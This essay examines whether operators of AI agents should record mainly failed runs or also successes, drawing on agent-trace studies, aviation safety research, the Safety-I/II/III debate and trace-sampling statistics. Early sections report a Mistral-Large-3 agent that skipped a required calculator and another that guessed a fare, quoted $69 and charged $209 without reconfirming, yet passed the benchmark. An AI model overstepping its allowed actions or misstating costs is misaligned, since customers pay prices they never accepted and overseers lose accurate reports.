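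The customer would bear the risk of a mistake, and probably didn't know that the agent was supposed to use a calculator. The rule exists to prevent wrong totals, which were unlikely for a sum this easy. But a calculator call would also have left a separate span in the trace, making the sum easier to check later.

The departure was harmless in this run, but it could cause errors if repeated across many runs. In Cao and colleagues' study, Mistral-Large-3 told a customer that the total was $282 when the tool results implied $542. Models differ, so this doesn't prove that Claude would make such a mistake, but even an error rate of one in 1,000 would give ten wrong totals in 10,000 conversations. The habit might be acceptable if another program recalculated every total before anyone paid. An operator could measure the error rate by recalculating the sums in stored successful runs.

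### The $69 upgrade

A simulated airline customer asked Mistral-Large-3 to upgrade his ticket. The agent estimated the new fare at $200 without looking it up and told him the upgrade would cost $69, and he agreed. The fare was actually $340, and the agent charged $209 to his gift card without asking again. The final database matched the expected one, so the benchmark gave the run full marks.

Cao and colleagues write that the customer left believing he had paid $69, but their transcript shows that the agent reported the $209 afterwards, and that he then asked for three bags and thanked it at the end. A real customer might have objected, but a satisfied one would have rated the run well, so neither the database check nor the user rating would have caught the problem.

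The departure fails on all three questions. The customer had agreed to a lower price and paid the entire extra $140. The airline requires confirmation before a charge so that customers don't pay prices they haven't accepted, which is what happened here. Because the agent had guessed the fare, the gap between the quoted price and the charge could be any size next time. One tool call to look up the fare first would have avoided the problem.

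## What has been learned by studying ordinary successful work?

Researchers who study successful work have learned things they could not have learned from records of failures. For example, most flights into major US airports don't follow the published arrival route exactly, and most successful runs in one large study of AI agents included an error that the agent recovered from. Evidence that such knowledge has improved anyone's work is much harder to find.

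### What successful coding agents do

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, the November 2025 study that found failed runs to be longer, also looked for the strategies behind success. It compared three coding agents, OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus, on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. For bugs that only one agent had fixed, the researchers read all three attempts to see where they diverged.

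One of these bugs was in SymPy, an algebra program that gave a wrong answer when dividing polynomials. Prometheus and OpenHands both attributed the error to how SymPy handled symbols, then tried to patch the new errors their changes caused. SWE-agent added a check that compared the simplified result with the original value and kept the original number type if the two differed. SWE-agent's fix worked, though the project's own fix showed a better grasp of the mathematics. The researchers suggest that such defensive programming can make up for a lack of subject knowledge.

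Another bug was in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Prometheus recognised how Django usually handles such cases and made a small change in the same style, while the other two agents wrote complicated changes that missed the cause. The researchers attribute this to Prometheus's habit of gathering context from the surrounding code. But on a bug in Pylint, a tool that checks code for mistakes, Prometheus had the right idea and then gathered context for so long that it reached a limit before writing a fix.

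The same habit therefore appears in both a success and a failure, and three bugs are too few to show how often it helps. The agents also ran on different models, which may explain some of the differences. Nobody tested whether an agent would fix more bugs if it copied another's strategy.

In a larger comparison, the researchers checked each agent's changes against the reference fix in the benchmark's answer key. Successful attempts changed all the right files 92% to 97% of the time, and failed attempts 59% to 81%. The gap was smaller for functions (named blocks of code). At least one function that the reference fix had changed was missed in 73% to 86% of failed attempts and 67% to 79% of successful ones, and for OpenHands on one set of tasks the share was 73% in both groups. An agent can often fix a bug in more than one place. An engineer who read only the failed attempts would have difficulty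 learning this, and might decide that the agents needed to get better at finding the right function.

### Failure types and recoveries

Researchers have sorted agents' failures into types many times. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a list of 14 ways in which teams of agents fail and an analysis of how agents fail their users, based on 20,574 real coding sessions. It adds its own list, based on 1,184 failed runs in which agents operated a computer through its command line.

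For each failed run, they identified the error that decided the outcome and assigned it to one of nine types. The most common type, at 31%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. In one run, the agent tried to use sudo, a command for acting as an administrator, and got the message "not found". It concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder it needed, and eventually created one in the wrong place.

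Zhao and colleagues also had 610 successful runs on the same 89 tasks. They didn't sort these into types, but three of their 14 findings come from examining how successful runs dealt with errors. In 71% of the successes, the agent recovered from at least one error. Visible signs of an error appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), but the agent responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successes and only 37% of the failures. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

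The researchers could have listed the nine types of error by studying only the failures, but they needed the successes to learn that successful agents get about as many warnings as failed ones. This comparison suggests that developers should help agents act on the warnings they already receive, whereas a list of errors mainly suggests preventing the errors.

The true difference is probably smaller than the gap between 92% and 37%. Zhao and colleagues counted responses in a failed run only up to the point after which it never recovered, and half of the failed runs had reached that point by about step 12. Successful runs have no such point, so their agents had longer to respond. They also used models from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have replaced, and didn't test whether training an agent to respond to warnings would make it succeed more often.

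### Everyday use of Claude

Companies that sell agents can study everyday work in addition to benchmark tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies built on Claude. A Claude model classified the records, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them to check the classifications.

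The study measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by a person. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September.

Experienced users gave Claude more freedom than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. People with 750 sessions behind them let Claude act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it for around 10 sessions. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop checking every action in advance and step in when they see a need. Because people often interrupt when something is going wrong, an analyst who had only the interruptions might conclude that experienced users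 got worse results or trusted the agent less.

On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Such a question produces no error, so logging triggered by errors would miss it, even though it may prevent much wasted work. Anthropic didn't measure whether the questions improved the results, and warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

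Anthropic examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that other companies had built. It judged that 73% of the calls had a person involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible. But it couldn't reliably link calls from the same run, so it could describe what the agents did but not how their runs turned out.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to studying success. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and judged whether the person had achieved their goal. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the transcript also contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved code changes. Claude separately rated how well the person seemed to understand the task.

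Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, such as a failed test, novices still reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices' troubled sessions failed with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic adjusted these figures for the type, subject and estimated value of the work, the month, and whether the person worked in software. Training as a programmer mattered less than understanding the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

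Part of this link may come from Anthropic's definitions. One sign of expertise was what the person asked Claude to verify, and a person who asks for tests is more likely to have passing tests in the transcript as evidence of success. But on a looser measure that requires no such evidence, novices still did worse, achieving at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91% to 92% for people rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone went on to use the code.

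Anthropic's autonomy study reports that Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and that the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the product kept changing during those months, and Anthropic doesn't credit the improvement to studying successful sessions.

### What NASA found in routine flights

In their 2019 NASA report, Holbrook and colleagues looked for data on what pilots and air traffic controllers do well. They interviewed 21 airline pilots, mostly about unplanned events during routine flights, and 12 control tower staff with an average of 33 years' experience.

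The interviews yielded a list of strategies for anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning. For example, pilots predict when a published procedure won't suit the conditions, prepare an alternative, and decide what would make them switch to it. They listen to other crews on the radio and judge colleagues' stress from their voices. Pilots also described reporting a bird strike on the shared frequency, which didn't help their own flight but gave crews behind them information they could act on.

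Incident reports seldom contain such details. All 12 controllers had filed incident reports, but none had used one to describe something done well. They said that adapting to routine disturbances was "what they get paid to do". Nine estimated that at least once a week they made decisions not spelled out in any procedure.

The researchers then looked for signs of these strategies in flight-recorder data. Before take-off, pilots must move the rudder and other control surfaces through their full range, but they can choose when. In 980 departures from Barcelona, 49% of crews did it at the same turn, onto the taxiway beside the runway. Pilots can probably see the queue from there and judge how long they have left, but the recorder data don't show whether this was the reason.

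The researchers also trained an algorithm on 500 flights that had been too fast at 1,000 feet and 500 that had not, so that it could recognise conditions that tend to come before excessive speed. They then looked for normal flights on which its risk score rose and then fell. On one, the pilot selected a lower speed and the score dropped sharply. The pilot may have prevented a problem, or the algorithm may have given a false alarm.

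The NASA report describes an earlier analysis by Stewart and colleagues, which found that only 12.4% of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports kept fully to the published path and altitudes. If an investigator found that a crashed aircraft had strayed from its published path or altitudes, the same would be true of about seven in eight flights. The analysis doesn't explain why crews deviate, though some may be avoiding storms.

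Holbrook and colleagues made eight recommendations, such as defining safety partly by the presence of desired behaviours, but they didn't measure whether following them makes flying safer. NASA's later work has also concentrated on how to collect the data. In *The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations. Part II* (2024), Billman, Hobbs and colleagues tried a survey as a cheaper method than interviews or cockpit observers. Two groups, of 25 and 65 pilots, answered questions about their flights, mainly about briefings, anticipation and monitoring. Relatively few of the flights had gone exactly as planned, and pilots routinely anticipated changes and adapted to them.

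### Observers at American Airlines

American Airlines has gone further than NASA in making such research part of its normal business. Its Learning and Improvement Team puts trained observers in the cockpit to record what crews do well. The airline's *Charting a New Approach* (2021) analyses the first 100 flights, on which observers recorded 2,052 useful behaviours.

The team sorted the behaviours into learning, planning, adapting and coordinating. Coordinating made up about half of them and learning only 7%. The airline points out that coordinating is easy to observe because pilots do it by talking, while learning is harder to observe. An observer's notes can therefore leave out a pilot's unspoken reasoning.

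Observers saw no outside pressure prompting 58% of the behaviours. In these cases, crews were planning ahead or sharing knowledge before anything had gone wrong, which observers looking for threats and errors would probably have missed. Air traffic control and weather were the most common pressures on crews, as they had already been in more than 3,000 observations from the airline's error-focused programme.

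One pilot flies while the other monitors, and the team's most surprising finding was that crews showed the fewest useful behaviours when the first officer flew and the captain monitored. Yet in a survey of 102 pilots, captains who had a preference said by more than five to one that the crew performs better when they monitor than when they fly. The airline thinks it may have found one of the first objective measures of cockpit culture.

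However, a flight with more recorded behaviours isn't necessarily safer, because a crew with little to sort out may say less. The coding was also unreliable at first. When four observers coded the same material, all four chose the same behaviour only 27% of the time. The airline then wrote a detailed codebook, and about 15% of the codes from new observers who trained with it needed correcting. Observers who came from the error-focused programme said they took about six months to learn to look for what went well.

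The team also interviews pilots about everyday work. During the pandemic, one pilot described returning from a long absence and calling out "max power", a phrase from the aircraft he had flown before, when he should have used a different one. The first officer asked, "what was that?", and the pilot realised his mistake. Others said they now told colleagues at the start of a trip how long they had been away. The airline published these accounts for its other pilots, who might not have heard them through its incident reports.

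Instructors use examples from the observations and interviews in training. But the airline's own white paper, which raises the question of what changes the airline has made to enhance safety with the new data, doesn't report a measured effect on safety. *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*, an Aviation Week opinion piece by the president of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, says the directors of the programmes at American and Southwest Airlines have seen results, but gives no figures.

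### "How did things go right?"

In software operations, there is less to report. In a March 2019 talk to reliability engineers, *How Did Things Go Right?*, Ryan Kitchens of Netflix argued that learning only from failure is limiting, and that engineers should ask what is going on when nothing seems to be happening (Kitchens, 2019).

Kitchens subtitled his talk "Learning more from incidents", and his advice was mainly about investigating them. He wanted engineers to ask what kept a failure from being worse and how teams adapted when prevention didn't work. In an interview on QCon New York's page for another version of the talk, *How Did Things Go Right?*, he says that part of the job of his team of about ten people was to help Netflix learn from incidents. Incidents include successful work, such as repairs, but they are a poor guide to how work goes on days without incidents.

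Seven years later, Lorin Hochstein wrote on his blog Surfing Complexity that he didn't know of any reliability group at a technology company that studies normal work in this way. He acknowledges that such groups may exist but not write about it. He counts himself among the engineers most interested in the idea, but even they mostly try to improve incident investigations.

Hochstein thinks the work itself is part of the reason. An observer can watch a crew fly an aircraft, but software engineers mostly work alone at a computer, and their messages show only some of what they do. He expects interviews to be the best source. The closest example he can think of to a study of normal work is a new employee shadowing a colleague. Companies survey their developers, but they ask about problems with tools. Even if a company learned what was going well, he says, the industry has no experience using that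 knowledge to improve reliability.

### Testing whether it helps

Even if studying success reduced accidents, airlines would struggle to show it. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, with one fatal accident per 10 million operations, the effect of a safety intervention could take up to six years to appear in the statistics. By then, thousands of other things would have changed. An airline could measure something more common, such as how often planes land too fast, but it would first need to show that this predicts accidents well.

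AI agents fail often enough for a much quicker test. Suppose the shop reads the records of its successful refunds, notices the email search, and adds that search to the agent's instructions, along with a check that the item matches the complaint. It could give the new instructions to a random half of its runs. If 2% of customers now have to write again about a refund and the change halved that, the shop would need about 4,600 refunds for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about five days at 1,000 refunds a day. Neither Anthropic's studies nor the two comparisons of coding agents include such a test.

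## Is it reasonable to record mainly failures?

Engineers repair software from records of failures every day, while evidence that studying successes improves an AI agent is hard to find. A failed refund also leaves a customer without £34, and somebody has to fix it. They may be unable to reproduce the failure, because an agent can handle the same request differently the next time, so the trace may be the only way to explain what happened. Error traces also take little storage, about 0.5% of the space needed for every trace in the example of a million runs with 5,000 errors.

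An operator with a small budget would therefore be right to start by recording failures, but it is harder to say whether it should record only failures.

### What it costs to keep everything

In February and March 2024, one large e-commerce system at Alibaba generated between 18.6 and 20.5 pebibytes of traces a day. A pebibyte is a little over a million gigabytes. Huang and colleagues, who studied Alibaba's tracing, estimated the storage cost for the five services with the most trace data. These averaged 7,639 gigabytes a day, and at 50 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping a month of traces would cost about $114,590 a month. It is unclear from their wording whether that figure is for each service or for all five. At the same price, storing a month of traces from the whole system would cost about $300 million a month. Alibaba sells cloud storage and presumably pays much less for its own, but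 even a tenth of that would be a lot to spend on records that people mostly don't read.

A company in this position has to discard most of its traces to limit costs, but it can choose which ones. In the million-run example, an operator that keeps all 5,000 errors could add 5,000 random successes and still store only 1% of the traces. Compression also helps. Huang and colleagues report that their method cuts storage to an average of 2.7% of the original.

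For a small service, cost is hardly a reason to record mainly failures. Suppose each of the shop's refund traces takes up 2.7 megabytes, the amount of telemetry Kovrr measured for a coding agent's four-step task. At 1,000 refunds a day, a month of complete traces would take up 81 gigabytes. Storing them would cost about $40 a month at the price in the Alibaba study, and storing a full year of traces would cost just under $500 a month.

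OpenTelemetry's guide suggests considering sampling for systems that produce 1,000 or more traces a second, and says it may not be appropriate for those that produce tens of small traces a second or fewer. The shop's agent completes about one refund every 90 seconds. The guide also warns that sampling takes engineers' time and can lose important information, and that paying for more storage may be cheaper. If the shop discards records of ordinary refunds to save money, it is following a practice meant for much busier systems.

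### What it costs to interrupt people

An alert takes someone's attention immediately. Google's engineers consider a page a significant use of someone's time, since it interrupts their work or their evening at home. Unnecessary alerts can also prolong outages by making the problem harder to diagnose. People tend to ignore alerts that come too often, which is called alert fatigue. It affected Google's Bigtable team, whose engineers answered many pages by rote or not at all.

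Suppose the shop sends an alert for each of its 10 daily errors, and also whenever the agent makes a second lookup, which happens in 50 successful refunds a day. Five out of six alerts would require no action, and staff would soon assume that the error alerts didn't either. Given Google's limit of a few urgent responses a day, even 10 errors may be too many to page someone for each one.

This is a very good reason to alert people only about failures, but a much weaker reason to record only failures, because a stored trace doesn't interrupt anyone. Google recommends keeping the rules that page people simple and robust, but says that studies running for months or years can tolerate more fragile data collection, because a few missed samples won't hide a long-term trend.

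Cooper (2020) argues in *The Emperor has no clothes*, a critique of Safety-II and related approaches, that analysing what goes right takes longer than analysing what goes wrong, and that people agree more easily on what counts as failure. The disputes over which rule-breaking agent runs count as successes suggest that he is right about the second point. An engineer with one free afternoon will probably fix more problems by reading ten errors than by reading ten ordinary refunds, but may still need an ordinary refund for comparison.

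### Whose data the record holds

A full trace of an ordinary refund contains a customer's complaint, email address and purchases. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart require organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and restrict how long they may keep data that identifies people. The shop can easily justify keeping the record of a failed refund, because somebody has to correct the mistake and reply to the customer. Possibly learning something from the other 990 conversations one day is a weaker reason for keeping them, and any of them could leak.

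So privacy, unlike cost, gives the shop a reason to treat failures differently from successes.

Detailed records can also expose employees. If a supervisor approves the agent's refunds, the traces may show how many seconds each approval took, and a manager could use this to rank supervisors. Supervisors who know about the ranking may change how they work, so the traces would no longer show what they ordinarily do. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who writes about safety engineering, describes a similar effect in *Safety-III* (2026). She says some industries tried rewarding the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. People hid minor incidents, and because nobody investigated these, serious accidents increased.

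Keeping only a small sample addresses much of the privacy objection. If the shop kept 10 random successful refunds a day along with its 10 errors, it would store data from about 20 customers a day instead of 1,000. It could also restrict who may read the traces and delete them after a few months. A specific written purpose, such as checking how the agent matches complaints to orders, would probably be easier to defend than a general wish to learn.

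Removing personal details is harder. If the shop blanked out the order numbers and email address in the kettle run, nobody could tell why the agent had searched twice. The shop would have to replace them with labels that still showed that the two order numbers differed and the email address matched.

### How many successes are enough

OpenTelemetry's claim that 1% of traces can accurately represent the rest is correct for a large service. In the million-run example, a 1% sample contains 9,950 successes. If the agent used an email search in 2% of its successful runs, an estimate from this sample would usually fall between 1.7% and 2.3%. The precision depends mainly on the number of traces in the sample, not on the percentage kept. The shop handles about 30,000 refunds a month, so a 1% sample would contain only about 300 traces, and its estimate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.6%.

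An analyst who only wants to learn what the agent does needs fewer traces. Reading 100 random successes takes about a day and gives an 87% chance of finding at least one email search. Everyday adjustments are common, so a modest sample should contain many of them. An operator that keeps such a sample can reasonably answer critics who say its records ignore success.

But this answer works only if the sample is random and detailed enough, and somebody reads it. If the traces leave out text, for example, storing more of them won't explain the agent's choices.

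OpenTelemetry also recommends sampling for systems whose traffic is mostly healthy and varies little. That advice suits web page requests better than an agent's work, because an agent can reach the same result in several ways or mark a wrong refund "OK". In the example where 50 of the 990 daily refunds without an error had gone wrong unnoticed, someone who read 100 of those 990 at random would find about five bad ones. So even an operator who cares only about failures has a reason to read some runs marked successful.

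### Is Safety-I a fair description?

The case for Safety-II relies on a contrast with Safety-I, and Leveson thinks Hollnagel has misdescribed how engineers manage safety. She says that safety work has never been purely reactive. Investigating accidents is a small part of it. Hospitals, for example, sterilise their instruments without waiting for an outbreak. Engineers begin with hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to a loss. They work out how each hazard could arise and try to eliminate it through design. For instance, a nurse may connect a feeding tube to the wrong line. The best solution is to make connectors that don't fit together. If that costs too much, the hospital can introduce procedures that make the mistake rarer, and ways to notice and reverse it.

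Leveson made an earlier version of the argument in *Safety III* (2020), where she says that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. She also rejects the idea that engineers regard people mainly as a hazard, and says engineers keep people in systems because people can handle unexpected events.

Rebecca Lawton, a psychologist who works on patient safety, thinks hospitals have applied the older approach badly. In 1991 she began a PhD on why British railway shunters, who couple and uncouple trains, broke safety rules when about one in 1,000 of them died at work each year. Her supervisor was James Reason, a founder of the approach that Hollnagel criticises. He sent her to train as a shunter, and she found that shunters broke rules to get the job done when radios didn't work or a curved track hid the driver. In *It Ain't What You Do (But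 the Way That You Do It)*, Lawton (2018) points out that this was a study of everyday work, years before anyone called it Safety-II. She thinks the problem is that hospitals investigate incidents poorly and then respond with new procedures and retraining, even when the investigation pointed to other causes.

Defenders of Safety-II have conceded part of this. In *Where is Patient Safety Research and Practice Heading?*, Mannion and Braithwaite (2018) accept that some of the earliest thinkers had a sophisticated view of complex systems, but say many others did not. In *Resilience Engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities*, Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues maintain that patient safety did develop around simple models of error and compliance. The publisher's description of Hollnagel's *From Safety to Safely* (2026) still calls Safety-I the conventional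 interpretation of safety.

Leveson goes somewhat too far in criticizing Safety-I as purely reactive, since Hollnagel's definition includes responding to risks identified in advance. Standard safety engineering, as she describes it, also resembles Safety-I in an important way, because engineers explain accidents as chains of failures and look for a root cause at the start. She considers this approach inadequate for complex systems, which is one reason she proposes an alternative called Safety-III.

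But her objection is a useful warning about software. Programmers test and review code before release, and little of that work appears in telemetry, so a log full of errors doesn't show that they thought about safety only after something broke.

### Do success and failure share causes?

Leveson finds it hard to understand Hollnagel's claim that things happen in basically the same way whatever the outcome. A car stops safely because the driver brakes in time, and it crashes because the driver doesn't. She says investigators already know why cars usually stop, so they need to find out what was different when one crashed.

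Hollnagel explained in a PSNet interview, *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019), that even when something goes wrong, people were doing what they thought was right, given their information, time and resources. He gave the example of nurses who had orders to take computer trolleys everywhere but couldn't take them into sterile rooms, so they had to find workarounds. *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* (2026) makes the more careful claim that the same variation in how people work can help care succeed in everyday practice and contribute to harm under different conditions.

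One of Leveson's own cases fits this version well. A nurse had never given a certain medication before surgery in similar cases, and no harm had resulted. The hospital then introduced a new operation that required the medication, but nobody told the nurse that giving it was now her job. She left it out as usual, and the patient was harmed. Leveson concludes that the hospital should change how it communicates and assigns responsibility. Hollnagel could agree and add that an investigator who didn't know the nurse's usual practice would misunderstand her mistake.

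The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If a cause includes all the circumstances, the harmful operation had a different cause from the safe ones, because only the last patient needed the medication. If it includes only what the nurse did, all the operations had the same cause. Similarly, the refund agent makes the same email search whether a customer has bought one kettle or two, so an engineer needs to compare the two runs to find the circumstance that matters.

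This is enough to justify keeping some successes for comparison, but it doesn't establish that most failures come from ordinary adjustments. When the payment service times out, for instance, a component has stopped working. Hollnagel and colleagues accept that malfunctions explain some bad outcomes.

### Can ordinary work warn of a disaster?

Leveson calls it "folly" to try to learn from success. Her most serious objection is that success can mislead people about risk. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, treated patients hundreds of times before a design flaw and changes in how operators used it led to a massive overdose. People who skip a step and see no harm conclude that skipping it is safe. Leveson argues that people usually discover the limits of safe operation only by exceeding them.

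A short run of successes is weak evidence that serious failures are rare. If a procedure harms one patient in 10,000, there is a 99% chance that its first 100 uses will harm nobody. Even if it harms three in 100, that chance is still about 5%. An analyst who reads the records of 100 successful refunds will learn how the agent usually works, but very little about how likely a disaster is.

Cooper also doubts that the presence of good practices predicts safety. Since 1994, the Australian construction industry has used "positive performance indicators", which measure what companies do to manage safety. Cooper reports that researchers have rarely found reliable links between these measures and safety outcomes. This is evidence against replacing accident figures with a tally of good practices, but it is weaker evidence on whether examining how people do their work is useful.

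Cooper's other argument is less convincing. He calculates that a 99.9% annual survival rate among America's 125 million workers would mean 125,000 deaths, compared with the 5,333 workers who died on the job in 2019. This shows that a high success rate can still mean many deaths, but not that a focus on failures saved the other 119,667 people, as Cooper suggests it may have.

Hollnagel and colleagues tell readers to stay alert to failure and guard against optimism and confirmation bias. But their advice to choose events by frequency instead of severity is hard to apply to disasters. Suppose one wrong refund of £34 a day costs the shop about £12,400 a year, while a rare fault costs £1 million once every 20 years, or £50,000 a year on average. If the shop studied only its most frequent events, it would miss the more expensive problem. Aven (2022) observes in *A risk science perspective on the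 discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II* that the literature on Safety-I, Safety-II and Safety-III addresses risk only to a limited degree.

Leveson says, though, that extensive data collection during ordinary operation has played an important role in making aviation and nuclear power safer. Engineers use such data to check whether the assumptions behind a design still hold, ideally before an accident.

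One hazard is that the refund agent pays before matching the item to the complaint. Following Leveson's approach, the shop could record on every run whether the agent had made the match. A run that skipped the check but happened to refund the right kettle would then count as a warning, even though the customer was satisfied and the software marked it "OK". Leveson would study that run because it was hazardous, and Hollnagel would study it because it was ordinary work, but a shop that logs only errors would have no record of it.

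The critics have a stronger case when they ask for results. Cooper found no published, peer-reviewed evidence that Safety-II or its relatives reduce injuries. A later study in an emergency department, *A Safety-II approach to learn from practice variation in the diagnostic process* (2025), still reports that few Safety-II studies have led to improvements in care. When PSNet's interviewer asked Hollnagel for an example of a real improvement in health care, he described the nurses' trolleys but gave no measured benefit. He also said that letting staff talk about their daily work brings benefits only in the longer term. That may be true, but an organisation deciding how to spend its money this year has little evidence that Safety-II would improve its results.

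### Alerting, storage and learning

The argument about attention concerns alerting, and neither Hollnagel nor Leveson gives a reason to page anyone about a routine success.

The arguments from cost, privacy and sample size are about storage. Cost limits how many traces a large service can keep, but it hardly matters for a shop with 1,000 refunds a day. Privacy is a reason to keep fewer successes than failures and to delete the successes sooner. If a small sample of successes is enough, an operator can discard the rest, as long as it chooses the sample at random.

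The theoretical dispute is about learning, so it affects what a trace should contain and how long people should spend reading it. If Leveson is right, the shop should mainly look for hazards in its ordinary runs, while Hollnagel would have it look for useful adjustments such as the email search. The shop could do either by reading ten random refund traces a day, as long as they included the complaint and the orders the agent had looked up.

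## What would have to be recorded to study success?

Ten random refunds a day are about 1% of what the shop's agent does. Someone reading them can draw conclusions about the other 99% only if the sampler recorded how it chose the ten.

### A weight for every run

If a run had a 1% chance of staying in the record, it stands for 100 runs, itself included. This number, 1 divided by the inclusion probability, is the run's weight. To estimate how many runs have some feature, an analyst finds the kept runs that have it and adds up their weights:

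estimated total = sum of 1/(inclusion probability) over the kept runs with the feature

*Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (Ertl, 2021) explains that such estimates are unbiased, meaning that over many draws they would average out to the true total. The probabilities can differ between runs, so an operator can keep errors and slow runs at higher rates than the rest, as long as a run's rate doesn't depend on the random number that decides whether to keep it.

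In the example of a million runs, the operator kept all 5,000 errors and a random 1% of the rest:

| | Kept | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Successes | 9,950 | 100 | 995,000 |
| Failures with an email search | 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 |
| Successes with an email search | 199 | 100 | 19,900 |

Of the stored runs with an email search, 88% are failures. Weighting the runs gives an estimate of 1,500 failures in 21,400 runs, or 7%, which is the true figure. Another random draw would usually have given an estimate between 6.2% and 8%.

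Weights help much less with rare events. If the sample contains a single success with a clever recovery, the estimate is 100 such runs, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 560.

Sampling weights don't help with runs that had no chance of selection. Ertl excludes sampling rates of zero because "unbiased estimation of something that is never sampled is impossible". Suppose the operator regards runs under five seconds as trivial and drops them all, and that these make up 300,000 of the successes. The sampler then keeps 6,950 successes, and the weights add up to 700,000 runs in total. A counter of completed runs still shows a million, so the analyst can tell that 300,000 are missing, but can't learn from the stored traces how the agent handled them. Comparing the sum of the weights with the counter is an easy check that any operator could make once a week.

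Gaps like this can arise for sensible reasons. *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of how coding agents fail, started with 7,936 runs and had 5,284 left after removing those that had timed out or were unusable. It then removed another 1,958 in which the agent had reached the right answer in fewer than ten steps, because such runs reveal little about failure. These short successes made up more than a third of the usable runs, and nobody could use the remaining 3,326 to learn how an agent solves a task quickly.

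*Control trace volume with OpenTelemetry tail-based sampling* (Meyer and Cai, Datadog blog) works through a configuration for an invented ride-hailing service. The configuration reduces 1.87 million traces to about 27,000, of which 48.5% are slow and 17.9% contain errors. The other third are chosen at random, at a rate of 1% for the two busiest services and 5% for the others. An analyst would therefore have to weight the randomly chosen traces by 100 for the two busiest services and by 20 for the others. The configuration also drops every successful health check, an automated request that only asks whether a service is running, but few people would need those records.

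Meyer and Cai recommend starting with the rules for errors and slowness, which they say carry "no risk of dropping important traces". This is true only if every important trace records a problem. They also advise always keeping 1% to 5% of healthy traces, and anyone studying success depends on those traces.

### Writing the weight down

OpenTelemetry has defined a standard place for this information. Each trace gets a random number, which we can treat as lying between 0 and 1, and the sampler keeps the trace if the number is at or above a threshold. A threshold of 0.75 keeps a quarter of all traces. The sampler stores the threshold with the trace, as OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* describes, so any later program can work out the probability (1 − 0.75 = 0.25) and the weight (1/0.25 = 4). Elastic's *How we fixed head-based sampling in OpenTelemetry* explains that the company's software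 uses the threshold to estimate the original number of requests from a sample.

The standard tail sampler doesn't record the threshold by default. OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* lists recording the threshold and recording which rule kept a trace as alpha features, which are off until an operator turns them on. An operator who uses the defaults has to work out the weights from old configuration files.

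Turning on the threshold feature can also change how many ordinary runs the sampler keeps. In OpenSearch's combination of 5% head sampling and a tail rule that keeps 20% of ordinary runs, an ordinary run has a 1% chance of being kept if the two stages use separate random numbers. With the threshold feature on, both stages compare the same number with their thresholds, so every run that passes the 5% test also passes the 20% test. The store receives five times as many ordinary runs as the operator planned, and each should have a weight of 20 instead of 100. An analyst who assumed the old weight would overestimate every total for ordinary runs fivefold.

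### How many runs are enough

How many random runs the shop needs depends on what it wants to learn. If a pattern occurs in a share *s* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. Estimating a share *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence takes about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² runs.

| Aim | Random runs needed | Days at ten a day |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing a pattern present in 10% of runs | 29 | 3 |
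| 95% chance of seeing a pattern present in 1% of runs | 299 | 30 |
| 95% chance of seeing a pattern present in 0.1% of runs | 2,995 | 300 |
| Estimating a share of about 10% to within 2 points | 865 | 87 |

If the pattern doesn't appear in any of the 299 runs, the shop can be fairly confident that it occurs in less than 1% of runs. To understand the pattern, the shop would want more than one example, perhaps a dozen. Each record also needs the agent's version, because if the shop switches to a new model halfway through the 87 days, the estimate describes a mixture of two agents.

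A sampler can collect examples of uncommon work faster by keeping a larger share of it. Honeycomb's *Bringing the Most Advanced Sampling to the OpenTelemetry Collector* describes a sampler that groups similar traces and divides the storage budget among the groups in proportion to the logarithm of their size. Of the shop's 990 daily refunds without an error, 940 need one order lookup and 50 need two. A flat 10% sample would keep about 94 of the one-lookup refunds and 5 of the two-lookup refunds. Dividing the same 99 places by logarithm would keep about 63 and 36. Each kept trace would then represent roughly 15 one-lookup refunds or 1.4 two-lookup refunds. Honeycomb's sampler records these weights on the traces, so an analyst could still estimate totals correctly.

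The operator has to choose what makes two traces similar. Honeycomb suggests attributes such as the page requested, the customer's account and the services involved. For an agent, the sequence of tools it calls would probably be more useful, but agents vary their steps so much that nearly every long run might end up in its own group.

### Successes to set beside each failure

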